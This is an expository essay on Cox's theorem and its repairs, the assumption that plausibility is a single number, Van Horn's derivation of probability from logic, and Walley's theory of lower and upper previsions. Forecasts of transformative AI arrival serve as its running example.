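Snow is right about the history, and the theorem follows from Cox's 1946 assumptions taken together. But nothing in the twelve possibilities Halpern's believer considers gives her a reason to accept an equation about three plausibilities that she never has to combine. The reason has to come from treating F as a general rule of reasoning that she would also use for other problems. The various repairs make this an explicit assumption.

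### Supplying the missing chain

Halpern's believer cannot use the same F for both her own domain and a problem about an urn. Suppose the urn holds 19 balls. Of these, 11 are marked, 5 of the marked balls are red, and 3 of those 5 are striped. For one random draw, the plausibility of a marked ball is 11/19, of red given marked is 5/11, and of striped given both is 3/5. Her own domain lacks this chain of conditional plausibilities. She gives each ball a plausibility of 1/19, so she gives 3/19 to drawing a ball that is marked, red and striped. But if she uses F to combine 5/19, the plausibility of "marked and red", with 3/5, she gets (3 − δ)/19.

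Halpern turns the general idea into a theorem about many domains. It assumes that the same F and S apply in every domain, and that for any three values between 0 and 1, some domain contains a chain whose steps come arbitrarily close to those values. Each domain can be finite, but there must be infinitely many of them. Halpern considers this perhaps the most reasonable of the additional assumptions and thinks it fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. Van Horn defends a similar position in his 2003 guide to the theorem, arguing that even a fixed, finite set of propositions can have infinitely many plausibilities if there is no limit on the information a person might have about them.

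Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 that relies on a density condition. For any three target values and any margin of error, a single domain must contain a chain of propositions whose three steps fall within that margin of the targets. Since F is continuous, the associativity equation then holds everywhere. The condition forces the domain to be infinite, and according to Halpern, even Paris did not find it very appealing. Terenin and Draper complain that a theorem with this condition doesn't apply to the roll of a pair of dice.

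A person whose problem is finite can meet the density condition by adding coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally plausible outcomes, so a set of 593 outcomes has plausibility 0.5791, which approximates 11/19 (0.5789). She can use ten more tosses to approximate 5/11 with 465/1,024, and another ten to approximate 3/5 with 614/1,024. With longer runs, the chain comes as close to the three values as she likes. Halpern proves that if a person can extend her beliefs to a larger domain of this kind, and they still satisfy Cox's axioms and Paris's conditions there, then her original beliefs were probabilities on some scale.

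Her plausibilities for the coins must also fill the range from 0 to 1 without gaps, which adding coins does not guarantee. The forecaster with three grades of belief could add any number of coins and still give ½ to every open proposition about them, so she would find ten heads in a row exactly as plausible as one head. The requirement that F be strictly increasing rules her out. Halpern objects that the extension makes people form beliefs about events they never wanted to consider, though he notes that such an assumption is fairly standard and that Savage makes one too.

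In *What is the plausibility of probability?*, Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) make a weaker assumption, called refinability. If a plausibility p occurs anywhere in a model, it must be possible to divide any proposition that isn't false so that one part has plausibility p given the whole. In Halpern's example, this lets us divide the single possibility at which the chain in group 2 stopped. The value 3/5 occurs in group 1, so we can add a detail that has plausibility 3/5 given that possibility, which supplies the missing chain. Arnborg and Sjödin show that refinability gives Cox's result for models with finitely many plausibility values. They also find infinite models that satisfy refinability but can't be turned into standard probability by any change of scale, and for these they allow infinitesimal probabilities.

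Terenin and Draper assume that a person whose plausibilities for a problem satisfy their other axioms can imagine the problem occurring twice, use F to combine a proposition about one occurrence with one about the other, and still satisfy the axioms. Three occurrences of Halpern's problem can supply 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, one value each. Their theorem therefore covers a finite problem such as the roll of two dice.

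Repetition is a stranger idea for the arrival of transformative AI, which can happen only once. A forecaster would have to imagine separate worlds whose outcomes carry no information about one another. Tosses of Savage's trick coin, for example, don't meet this condition, because one toss reveals the next. But the axiom requires only that she could treat such repetitions consistently, not that they ever happen.

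### Repairs that do without chains

Halpern reports a conjecture by Nir Friedman that Cox's theorem holds on a single finite domain if no two different conditional propositions have the same plausibility, except those that are certain or impossible. This condition would exclude Halpern's counterexample, which depends on coincidences such as the two occurrences of 3/5. It would also exclude a fair die, because its six faces are equally plausible.

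Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, replace associativity with an assumption about units. They picture a plausibility as a point on a line between a known falsehood and a known truth, and hold that a person should be able to state it on any numerical scale someone asks for. This makes F homogeneous, so multiplying its first argument by a number multiplies the result by the same number. Then F(x, y) = x × F(1, y), and since F(1, y) = y, F is multiplication. In Halpern's example, group 4 would then have to give 3/19. Dupré and Tipler published a five-axiom version of the proof in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (2009).

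The assumption is so strong that it makes a version of Cox's theorem trivial to prove, as Terenin and Draper remark. It also excludes some reasoners whom Cox would accept. Suppose someone has probabilities but reports 2ᴾ − 1 in place of each probability P. Her scale still runs from 0 to 1. If two independent propositions each have probability ½, she reports 0.414 for each and 0.189 for their conjunction, but the product of her two reports is 0.172. Halpern's complaint about associativity applies here too, because a person who doubts the product rule has little reason to grant an assumption from which it follows in one line.

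Later proofs drop more of Cox's argument. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, needs neither a density condition nor F. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, also works with finite collections of statements. He gives each statement a single value, which may be a complex number, and treats every collection as part of a larger one in which its statements keep their values. With some further principles, he proves that on a suitable scale the values of mutually exclusive statements add. Ordinary probabilities are the special case that stays stable when one restricts attention to part of a collection. Embedding a collection in a larger one resembles Halpern's step of adding coins, but Surace derives addition without using Cox's product rule.

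The original derivation still needs an extra assumption. Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, restates that Cox's axioms require density and that density excludes a single coin toss. He describes Terenin and Draper's paper as an unpublished preprint and is working to extend its idea to quantum experiments, whose propositions do not follow ordinary Boolean logic.

### How much room the gap leaves a forecaster

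A forecaster who divides the future into a few periods, such as transformative AI arriving by 2030, by 2035 or later, has a finite domain. In principle, she could cite Halpern and say that Cox's theorem doesn't apply to her. But she would then have to refuse to consider coin tosses alongside her AI propositions, or combine plausibilities by one rule for AI and another for coins. Few forecasters would want either. Anyone who can compare a bet on transformative AI with a bet on a coin toss has already put both in one domain, and has little reason to exclude many more tosses.

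A more realistic objector uses only a few grades of belief, perhaps seven phrases from "almost impossible" to "almost certain". Halpern points out that all the versions of the theorem he knows exclude a notion of belief with finitely many grades. Coin tosses are a problem for this objector too. Each additional head makes a run of heads less plausible, so she eventually runs out of phrases and has to use the same one for two runs of different lengths. If she agrees that the longer run is still less plausible, her phrases only approximate a finer scale of belief. If she insists that the two are equally plausible, she rejects the assumption that F is strictly increasing in a case where almost everyone would accept it.

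None of this helps a forecaster who has a credal set. Halpern's believer and the believer with three grades both assign each proposition a single number, so these examples show only that such numbers can fail to be probabilities.

Snow complained in the same exchange that later writers had misread Cox as requiring everyone to hold a single probability distribution. Van Horn replied that Cox's own views were irrelevant and that what mattered was whether the argument was compelling. He found Jaynes's version very convincing. Halpern (1999), in *Re: counterexample to cox*, agreed about Cox's views but was not convinced by Jaynes's version, and asked anyone who relies on such arguments to list the assumptions carefully. The assumption that matters most for imprecise credences is the use of real numbers. As Halpern notes, it rules out from the start the possibility that two propositions are incomparable.

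## The assumption that plausibility is a single number

If the plausibility of every proposition is a real number, then of any two propositions, either one is more plausible or both are equally plausible, because any two real numbers can be compared. This is the assumption of universal comparability. Van Horn describes the use of a single real number as arguably the most fundamental difference between the Bayesian approach to plausible reasoning and its rivals.

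A forecaster with a credal set rejects universal comparability. If her probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI by the end of 2035 range from 20% to 60%, she doesn't judge arrival to be more likely than, less likely than, or as likely as heads on a fair coin toss. Cox's derivation can't show that she is wrong, because it assumes from the start that each proposition's plausibility is a single number.

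For a finite list of propositions, assuming that plausibility is a number adds very little to assuming that every pair can be compared. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, explains that we can measure length in numbers because lengths already have the right order: of any two objects, one is at least as long as the other. Any ranking of finitely many items has a numerical representation if it is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). A ranking with gaps has no such representation. Gaps would therefore be a serious objection to precise credences, whereas the fact that nobody finds the number 0.69 in their head is a weak one. Elliott quotes a remark by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield that 69 or 732.6 would do just as well in a suitably structured system.

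### Cox's functions and lower probabilities

The forecaster could still attach one number to each proposition, such as her lower probability, but these numbers would not meet Cox's requirements. Suppose her range for a proposition A is 0.2 to 0.6 given some information and 0.2 to 0.9 given other information. Her lower probability for A is 0.2 in both cases, but her lower probability for not-A is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Cox's function S would have to map 0.2 to both 0.4 and 0.1, which no function can do.

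Keeping both bounds solves the problem for negation but not for conjunction. For negation, the lower bound for not-A is 1 minus the upper bound for A, and the upper bound for not-A is 1 minus the lower bound for A. For conjunction, let B be "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" and A be "AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2040". The table compares three credal sets, with each member written as its probability for B followed by its probability for A given B.

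| Members of the credal set | Range for B | Range for A given B | Range for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | exactly 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | exactly 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | exactly 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8) | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.64 |

All three sets have a lower probability of 0.5 for B and for A given B, but the lower probability of "A and B" is 0.4 in the top row and 0.25 in the others. So no function F can calculate the lower probability of "A and B" from the other two. The top and bottom rows also have the same upper bounds, but still differ on "A and B".

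In the top row, the committee member who thinks early arrival less likely also thinks it more dangerous. The two members disagree about each step, but both assign 0.4 to the two steps together. Someone who knew only the range for each step and multiplied the end points would report 0.25 to 0.64 for a probability on which the members agree.

The committee satisfies all but one of Cox's assumptions if we record both members' probabilities as a pair in a fixed order. B then has the pair (0.5, 0.8) and A given B has (0.8, 0.5). Multiplying member by member gives (0.4, 0.4) for "A and B", and subtracting each number from 1 gives the pair for a negation. The pair for "A and B" depends only on the pairs for B and for A given B, as Cox requires, and the associativity equation holds because it holds for each member. The assumption that fails is that a plausibility is a single real number, since neither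 (0.5, 0.8) nor (0.8, 0.5) is greater than the other.

An imprecise believer can therefore accept Cox's argument as a reason why each member of her credal set should be a probability function. Snow complained that later writers had made single distributions obligatory in Cox's name. On Snow's reading, Cox's notion of reasonable belief has room for many popular non-Bayesian systems, and credal sets fit that claim well.

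### Belief and doubt

The mathematician Glenn Shafer rejects the single number for a different reason. In a passage that Van Horn quotes, Shafer argues that a person's degree of belief in A doesn't reveal her degree of doubt, meaning how strongly she believes not-A, so a full description needs both. In his theory of belief functions, both can be low, and if she has no evidence either way, both can be 0. Dubois and Prade also require two numbers in their possibility theory. On one interpretation, Shafer's two numbers also give bounds on a probability, so a belief of 0.2 and a doubt of 0.4 correspond to a range from 0.2 to 0.6.

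Van Horn argued against this idea in a mailing-list exchange with Philippe Smets, who had developed a version of Shafer's theory. Smets held that belief in A could increase without belief in not-A decreasing. In *Re: About Cox approach* (1999), Van Horn replied that evidence for A is always evidence against not-A, so Smets's position would make sense only if A and not-A could both be true.

But the lower probabilities of A and not-A can both rise without contradiction. Suppose new evidence narrows the forecaster's range for A from 0.2–0.6 to 0.4–0.5. Her lower probability for A rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and her lower probability for not-A rises from 0.4 to 0.5. In every member of her set, the probabilities of A and not-A still add to 1. Van Horn conceded in the same message that he and Smets seemed to be using "degree of belief" for two different concepts, and he limited his criticism to theories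 that represent it by a single number.

He also thought it absurd to put bounds on a probability that only describes one's own state of knowledge, as if one were unsure what that state was. This objection works against someone who thinks she has an exact credence but can't find it, but not against Levi's kind of indeterminate judgement. A forecaster may know her own state of mind perfectly well and still not judge arrival by 2035 to be more likely than heads on a coin toss, less likely, or equally likely.

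### Reasons for comparing everything

Van Horn gives several reasons for using one number. One is that we measure time, distance and temperature with real numbers, so it seems reasonable to measure plausibility the same way. But we can lay any two rods side by side to see which is longer, and the imprecise believer questions whether we can compare any two propositions in a similar way.

Van Horn's other reasons are practical. A single number is the simplest option, and theories with two numbers lose the simple rule of maximising expected utility. He reports that Jaynes, in an appendix to *Probability Theory*, also defends universal comparability on pragmatic grounds. In the exchange with Smets, Van Horn asked what problem the extra complexity was meant to solve, and whether it ever gave better results than Bayesian methods properly applied.

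These are good reasons for an engineer to try precise probabilities first, but they are reasons of convenience and don't make it irrational to leave two propositions unranked. Van Horn himself calls the single number desirable only so long as it does not lead to an unsatisfactory theory.

A more direct argument for comparability uses a lottery. The forecaster chooses between $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and $100 if she holds the winning ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery. With no tickets she prefers the AI bet, and with all 100 she prefers the lottery. If she has an answer for every number of tickets in between, she must switch somewhere, and a lottery with more tickets can locate the switch as precisely as we like. Her credence is the share of tickets at which she switches.

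The forecaster whose credences range from 20% to 60% prefers the AI bet to fewer than 20 lottery tickets, and prefers more than 60 tickets to the AI bet. Between 20 and 60 tickets, she has no preference. She can lack a preference without considering the two bets equally good, though a defender of comparability may deny this. If 40 tickets were exactly as good to her as the AI bet, she would prefer 41 tickets to the bet, but she has no preference at 41 either. The lottery produces a single number only for someone who already ranks the AI bet against every possible number of tickets.

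A forecaster has to choose if someone insists, but that doesn't prove she has a ranking. People can accept one of two job offers without having decided that it is better.

The lottery also creates a difficulty for the imprecise believer. She has two exact switching points, at 20 and at 60 tickets. If her evidence is too thin to support one exact number, it is hard to see how it supports two. She can call the end points rough, but a defender of precise credences can say the same about 40%, so her case has to rest on the missing comparisons rather than a dislike of exact figures.

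One can also treat comparisons as basic and require only that they be consistent with one another. *The Bases of Probability* (1940) starts from the comparisons a person assents to at a given moment and studies the relations that must hold among them for consistency. This requirement restricts the comparisons she makes, but a further argument is needed to show that she must compare every pair. Halpern, who describes himself as a fan of probability, has listed several sets of assumptions strong enough to force a believer to use probability, and finds none of them particularly compelling.

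### Cox on probabilities that do not exist

In his 1946 article, Cox warns against assuming that every proposition has a plausibility given any other. He says that the plausibility that tomorrow will be warmer than today, given that Caesar invaded Britain, does not exist. His reason is that no reasonable relation connects the two statements.

Cox returns to the point in his 1961 book. Knowing that Aboriginal Australians use dingoes as half-tamed hunting dogs, he writes, makes it nearly certain that they are not vegetarians but leaves the probability of thundershowers tonight in the Shenandoah Valley entirely undefined. He adds that some probabilities are scarcely defined, except that they lie between impossibility and certainty.

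Cox thinks that exact probabilities are rare in ordinary reasoning too, not only in extreme examples like forecasting the weather from a fact about dingoes. We usually have to make do with approximations and "judgments of more or less". A Bayesian may object to the extreme examples on the grounds that a real forecaster uses everything she knows, and that this always includes something relevant.

Cox's rules specify how plausibilities relate to one another where they exist, and he did not claim that they always exist. His remark about probabilities that have no limits except impossibility and certainty comes close to describing a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. But he did not develop a theory of such limits, and he attributed the vagueness to measurement in general. A defender of exact credences can disagree with Cox on these points and still use his proof.

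### A theorem that does not assume numbers

Van Horn's later theorem is a more serious challenge to imprecise credences. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers or that any two can be compared. It uses a formal language in which symbols stand for simple statements. A formula X, called the premise, contains all the available information, and the plausibility of a formula A given X depends only on A and X.

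He has four requirements:

- R1: Logically equivalent premises give the same plausibilities, and propositions that are equivalent given the premise are equally plausible.
- R2: Defining a new symbol doesn't change the plausibility of any proposition that doesn't mention it.
- R3: Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing. Information is irrelevant if it is consistent and shares no symbols with the proposition or the premise.
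- R4: If the premise guarantees that A implies B, but not that B implies A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he proves that plausibilities are equivalent to probabilities, and he derives their values. A truth assignment makes each symbol either true or false. The probability of A given X is the share of the truth assignments satisfying X that also make A true.

The proof reduces every question to one about a list. Suppose six truth assignments satisfy the premise and two of them make A true. R2 lets us define a new symbol for each of the six. R1 then lets us rewrite the premise as "exactly one of these six is true", together with definitions of the old symbols in terms of the new ones, and rewrite A as "one of the first two is true". R2 also lets us drop the old symbols. Any other question with the counts two and six reduces to the same question about the list, so it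 has the same plausibility.

If we add an unrelated fact that could hold in any of k ways, both counts become k times as large, but by R3 the plausibility stays the same, so only the ratio matters. Finally, we can compare any two ratios by giving them a common denominator. For example, ⅓ and ½ become two out of six and three out of six. "One of the first two" implies "one of the first three" but not the reverse, so by R4 it is strictly less plausible. We have therefore derived universal comparability rather than assumed it.

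An imprecise believer therefore has to disagree with Van Horn on another point. Suppose the premise says only that exactly one of three options is true. Exchanging the names of two options leaves the premise unchanged, so R1 and R2 make those options equally plausible. A credal set can treat the two options alike in a weaker way. For every member that gives 0.5 to the first and 0.2 to the second, it can contain another that gives 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The set is then the same after the exchange, even though its members favour different options. The believer can say that symmetrical information gives her no reason to rank one option above the other, but that this isn't a reason to rank them equally.

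If she reports only her bounds, they conflict with R4. Van Horn considers a function with just three values, for "certainly false", "certainly true" and "anything else", and shows that it satisfies R1, R2 and R3. Complete ignorance likewise produces just three pairs of bounds, 0 to 0 for what is certainly false, 1 to 1 for what is certainly true, and 0 to 1 for everything else. R4 excludes this function because it requires a different value for every statement in a chain where each implies the next. The believer can reply that she respects the order R4 is meant to protect, even though her bounds don't show it. If every member of her set gives each open possibility some probability, then every member gives "one of the first three" a higher probability than "one of the first two".

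### What has to go into the premise

Someone who accepts all four requirements gets a single number only if one formula contains all her information. Van Horn himself raises the doubt that it can, because background knowledge may include "soft" relationships, in which some things merely tend to go together. He does not try to settle whether formulas can express all of these.

The theorem also gives equal weight to every truth assignment that satisfies the premise. This works well when a problem states its possibilities, as in a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes have two drawers each, with a coin in every drawer. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds one of each. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box, without knowing which box it is, and finds gold. The chance that the other drawer also holds gold is ⅔, because six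 arrangements of the coins in all the drawers fit the observation, and the other drawer holds gold in four of them. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Someone who counted only the two boxes it could be, and weighted them equally, would get ½.

Equal counting is less satisfactory for learning from experience. Suppose the premise records that ten predictions about AI progress have come true but contains nothing that connects the predictions. Half of the remaining truth assignments make an eleventh prediction true, so its probability is ½, just as it was before any of the ten came true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected equal counting because, under it, past experience would never influence our expectations.

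Van Horn responds by adding to the premise an unknown success rate, which can take any of many evenly spaced values, and a set of hidden states for each prediction. If the success rate is 70%, for example, each prediction is true in 70% of its hidden states. Counting all the combinations equally then gives the eleventh prediction a probability of about 11/12. Both the original premise and the expanded one satisfy R1 to R4, and these requirements don't determine which one a forecaster should use.

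A forecaster can use hidden states to obtain any fraction. If she wants 40% for transformative AI by the end of 2035, she can write a premise with five hidden states, two of which lead to arrival by then. If she wants 60%, she can make it three. If her evidence doesn't favour one of these premises over the others, she can use them all. Each gives her a probability function, and together these functions form a credal set that breaks none of the four requirements.

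### Life around Sirius and the date of transformative AI

Shafer used the star Sirius to argue that probability cannot represent ignorance. Most people have no idea whether there is life in orbit around it. If they divide their probability equally between "life" and "no life", "life" gets ½. If they instead divide it equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", "life" gets ⅓. Shafer's theory avoids the conflict by giving both "life" and "no life" a belief of 0 in either case.

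Van Horn gives a reply that he believes came from Jaynes. The longer list contains information, since it leaves out life without planets and so assumes that life requires planets. Different information may well lead to different probabilities. His 2017 theorem makes this exact:

| Premise | Truth assignments that satisfy it | Those with life | Probability of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty; one symbol, for life | 2 | 1 | ½ |
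| Empty; a second symbol, for planets | 4 | 2 | ½ |
| Life requires planets | 3 | 1 | ⅓ |
| Life requires water, and water requires planets | 4 | 1 | ¼ |
| A comet carrying microbes would have brought life | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |

Merely asking whether there are planets doesn't change the answer, so Shafer's inconsistency is gone. Cox's proof that two propositions cannot always both have probability ½ on no information doesn't apply to the theorem either. Cox's example relies on the fact that the king of spades is a spade, which Van Horn would require in the premise. With only that fact in the premise, the probability of drawing the king of spades is ⅓ and that of drawing a spade is ⅔. To get the usual 1/52 and ¼, the premise has to list all 52 cards.

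Nobody has a complete list of the possibilities for life around Sirius, as we do for a pack of cards. Each necessary condition we add makes life less probable, and each sufficient condition makes it more probable. An educated person knows many of both. Van Horn replies that she should include everything she knows, which would give her a definite number if she could do it. In practice, her answer will depend on which facts she thought to write down.

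The problem is harder for the arrival of transformative AI. Van Horn shows that one change of description is harmless. We can use a symbol for arrival in each year or a symbol for arrival by the end of each year, and both vocabularies give the same count and the same probabilities if the premise says that arrival by the end of one year implies arrival by the end of the next.

But the result does change with the way we divide the dates. Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, and the premise says only that exactly one possibility on a list is true:

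| List of possibilities | Length of list | Probability of arrival by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Each year from 2027 to 2035; later or never | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| By the end of 2035; each year from 2036 to 2050; later or never | 17 | 1/17 ≈ 6% |
| Each year from 2027 to 2050; later or never | 25 | 9/25 = 36% |
| Each year from 2027 to 2100; later or never | 75 | 9/75 = 12% |

The reply about Sirius doesn't help much here. "Life requires planets" is a fact about life, but a forecaster learns nothing about AI by noticing that there are nine years from 2027 to 2035. She knew that before she chose a list, and she could write down any of the four lists with the same knowledge.

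A defender of the theorem can insist on periods of equal length. That excludes the second list, which puts nine years into one period, but not the other three, which all use single years. Those three differ only in where they stop, yet their answers run from 12% to 90%. The rule also can't be applied to "never", which has no length. The forecaster might also think that equal amounts of computing power deserve equal weight, rather than equal numbers of years. Van Horn's earlier paper mentions a review by Kass and Wasserman of ways to represent ignorance with probabilities. He concludes from it that Bayesians have too many methods to choose from and no wide agreement on the right one, though he adds that the growing use of Bayesian methods in science suggests this need not be a serious obstacle. In much of science, however, new data soon outweigh the starting probabilities. A forecaster asked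 about 2035 has to answer before the outcome is known, so her starting assumptions can still make a large difference.

This doesn't prove that she should have a range. She may have good evidence about AI progress that favours one way of weighting the dates, which she can include in her premise. But the number then comes from that evidence and her judgement, and R1 to R4 only carry it through the calculation.

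### Propositions that are neither true nor false

Cox's theorem and Van Horn's both assume classical logic, in which "A or not-A" is always true (the law of excluded middle). The philosopher Mark Colyvan examines the logical assumptions of Cox's theorem in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* and concludes that it does not show the probability calculus to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* identifies excluded middle as the assumption Colyvan objects to, but keeps it because Van Horn aims to extend only classical logic.

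The objection matters if a forecast uses a vague term. Forecasters set different thresholds for transformative AI, and any one definition may still leave borderline cases. By the end of 2035, it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that AI has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who expects such a case might refuse to give full credence to "transformative AI has arrived or it has not".

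Van Horn deals with vagueness by separating degrees of plausibility from degrees of truth. After seeing Jim seated, we can have some degree of confidence that he is over six feet tall, a statement that is either true or false. "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true, even when we know his exact height. Van Horn restricts his logic to statements that are either true or false. He suggests treating a vague statement as one of these when that is a good enough approximation, or replacing it with a report such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

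A forecaster can do the same by asking whether a named panel will declare, by the end of 2035, that transformative AI has arrived. The panel will either declare it or not, so classical logic applies. But this is a different question from whether transformative AI will have arrived by then, because the panel might take years to agree, or might be wrong.

Rejecting excluded middle is also a much bigger step than adopting a credal set. Every probability function in a credal set gives "it has arrived or it has not" probability 1, so someone with imprecise credences can keep all of classical logic. A person who rejects excluded middle might still assign a single number to every proposition.

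## Walley's theory of lower and upper probabilities

Walley's 1991 book uses a theory of betting to determine which probability ranges a person can consistently hold together if she refuses to rank some pairs of propositions. The theory builds on de Finetti's work and on a first attempt by Peter Williams in 1975 to extend that work to imprecise probabilities.

### Buying prices and selling prices

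A gamble is an uncertain payoff that depends on the state of the world, such as a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. The lower prevision of a gamble f, L(f), is the highest price a person is committed to paying for it. The upper prevision, U(f), is the lowest price at which she is committed to selling it. Miranda notes in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the person will buy at any price below L(f), but the theory leaves open what she does at exactly L(f).

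Selling a gamble for $60 has the same effect as taking on the reverse gamble and receiving $60, so one function is enough:

U(f) = −L(−f)

For a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, L is the lower probability of A and U is the upper probability. Under the rule, the upper probability of A is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of not-A.

Walley measures payoffs in units of utility. Dollars are a fair substitute only when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth. Bets on an AI catastrophe add another problem, because money may be worth much less to the winner if the catastrophe happens. The dollar amounts below stand for units of utility.

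De Finetti made the stronger requirement that, for each gamble f, a person name a single price μ and accept the trade c × (f − μ) for any number c her opponent picked. She buys the gamble if c is positive and sells it if c is negative. The forecaster with credences of 0.4 in arrival by 2035 and 0.5 in non-arrival therefore had to sell both tickets and lose $10.

Now suppose 0.4 and 0.5 are her lower probabilities. She will buy the two tickets for $40 and $50, which leaves her $10 ahead. Her upper probabilities are 0.5 for arrival and 0.6 for non-arrival, so she will sell the pair only for $110 or more. Nobody can make a guaranteed profit from her by buying or selling the pair. An opponent could exploit the gap between 0.9 and 1 only if she had agreed to sell at her buying prices, and she hasn't. The betting argument therefore shows that if she buys and sells each ticket at a single price,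 those prices must obey the rules of probability, but it gives her no reason to have a single price.

At $45 she neither buys nor sells a ticket on arrival. The requirement to avoid certain losses doesn't determine whether it is wise to turn down both sides of a bet, which is a question about decisions.

Walley's theory shares one weakness with de Finetti's. Titelbaum, in Pettigrew and Weisberg's handbook, notes that the definition of belief as a betting rate ran into trouble with people whose betting varied over time, and that philosophers now tend to treat betting as only one aspect of having a credence. It is likewise safer to read lower previsions as the prices a rational person with certain beliefs would accept than as the beliefs themselves.

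### Avoiding sure loss

Walley's conditions rest on three assumptions about trades. A person should not accept a trade that loses value in every state. If she accepts one trade, she should accept any other that pays at least as much in every state. If she accepts several trades separately, she should accept them together, in any positive amounts.

A sure loss is a set of accepted bets that together lose money in every state. Her prices avoid sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ that she has priced (with repeats allowed),

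max over states ω of Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0

The term in brackets is her profit on a gamble bought at her highest price. The condition requires that, whatever collection she buys, she at least breaks even in some state. (With infinitely many states, the least upper bound replaces the maximum.)

A forecaster assigns a lower probability of 0.5 to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2030, 0.4 to it arriving from 2031 to 2040, and 0.2 to it arriving later or never. She will therefore pay $50, $40 and $20 for three tickets, each of which pays $100 if its outcome occurs. The tickets cost $110 altogether and exactly one pays, so she loses $10 whatever happens. If her last lower probability had been 0.1, the three would have added up to 1 and she would have had a precise credence in each outcome.

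With three periods, one can check the condition by simple addition. Long lists of gambles can be checked by linear programming, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) studies how to make this faster.

### Coherence

Prices can avoid sure loss and still be unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives a lower probability of 0.3 to transformative AI arriving by 2030 and only 0.2 to it arriving by 2040. She will then pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by 2030, but only $20 for the same ticket dated 2040. If she buys both at those prices and transformative AI arrives by 2030, she makes $150, so she avoids sure loss. But the 2040 ticket pays whenever the 2030 ticket does, so she should be willing to pay at least $30 for it. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* makes the same point more generally, noting that avoiding sure loss doesn't require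 someone to price a better gamble at least as high as a worse one.

Coherence closes the gap. It requires that no combination of the trades she accepts should commit her to a higher buying price than the one she stated. For every list of gambles as before, any further gamble f₀ and any whole number m from 0 upwards,

max over states ω of ( Σ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − m × [f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] ) ≥ 0

With m = 0 this is the condition for avoiding sure loss. To apply the general condition to the forecaster above, let f₁ be the 2030 ticket and f₀ the 2040 ticket, each paying 1, and let m = 1. The expression is −0.1 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 or after 2040, and −1.1 if it arrives in between. It is negative in every state, so her prices are incoherent.

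When a person has priced every gamble, coherence reduces to three rules. She pays at least the smallest amount a gamble can yield. If she doubles the payoffs, she doubles the price. And she will pay at least as much for two gambles together as for the two separately:

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g)

The main formal difference between the two theories is that the last rule is an equation for de Finetti's single prices. Walley's inequality allows for gambles that reduce each other's risk. For example, the tickets on arrival and non-arrival are together worth exactly $100, however little a cautious person would pay for each.

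*A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* compares avoiding sure loss to logical consistency, and coherence to logical closure (believing what follows from one's beliefs). The comparison is helpful because it shows that incurring sure loss is a more serious failure than incoherence alone. An incoherent forecaster who avoids sure loss has overlooked a consequence of her own betting prices, and she can fix the mistake without giving up any bet she was willing to accept.

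### What follows from three judgements

A forecaster rarely starts with a price for everything. Suppose she makes only three judgements about the periods a, b and c:

- P(a) ≥ 0.1
- P(c) ≥ 0.2
- P(b) ≥ P(a)

She will pay $10 for a ticket on transformative AI arriving by 2030 and $20 for a ticket on "later or never". She will also accept, at no charge, a swap that pays her $100 if it arrives from 2031 to 2040 and costs her $100 if it arrives by 2030.

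The three probabilities add up to 1, P(c) is at least 0.2, and P(b) is at least P(a), so 2 × P(a) can be at most 0.8. P(a) therefore lies in [0.1, 0.4]. P(b) is then at least 0.1 and at most 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The probability of arrival by 2040 is P(a) + P(b), which lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The same bounds come out of the trades themselves. She never said at what price she would sell a ticket on arrival by 2030. But suppose she takes half of the swap and buys half a ticket on "later or never":

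| Her gain or loss | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the swap, at no charge | −$50 | +$50 | $0 |
| Half a ticket on "later or never", for $10 | −$10 | −$10 | +$40 |
| Both together | −$60 | +$40 | +$40 |
| Selling a full ticket on "by 2030" for $40 | −$60 | +$40 | +$40 |

The last two rows are identical, so her earlier judgements already commit her to selling the 2030 ticket for $40, which corresponds to the upper bound of 0.4.

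Natural extension is the general version of this calculation. For any gamble f, it finds the highest price that the trades she already accepts, g₁, …, gₙ, would justify:

E(f) = max over λᵢ ≥ 0 of min over states ω of ( f(ω) − Σ λᵢ × [gᵢ(ω) − L(gᵢ)] )

The numbers λᵢ are the amounts of each accepted trade. In the table, both were one half. (In general, the maximum is again a least upper bound.) If her probabilities are precise, natural extension gives ordinary expected value, as *Uncertainty measures* (2021) notes.

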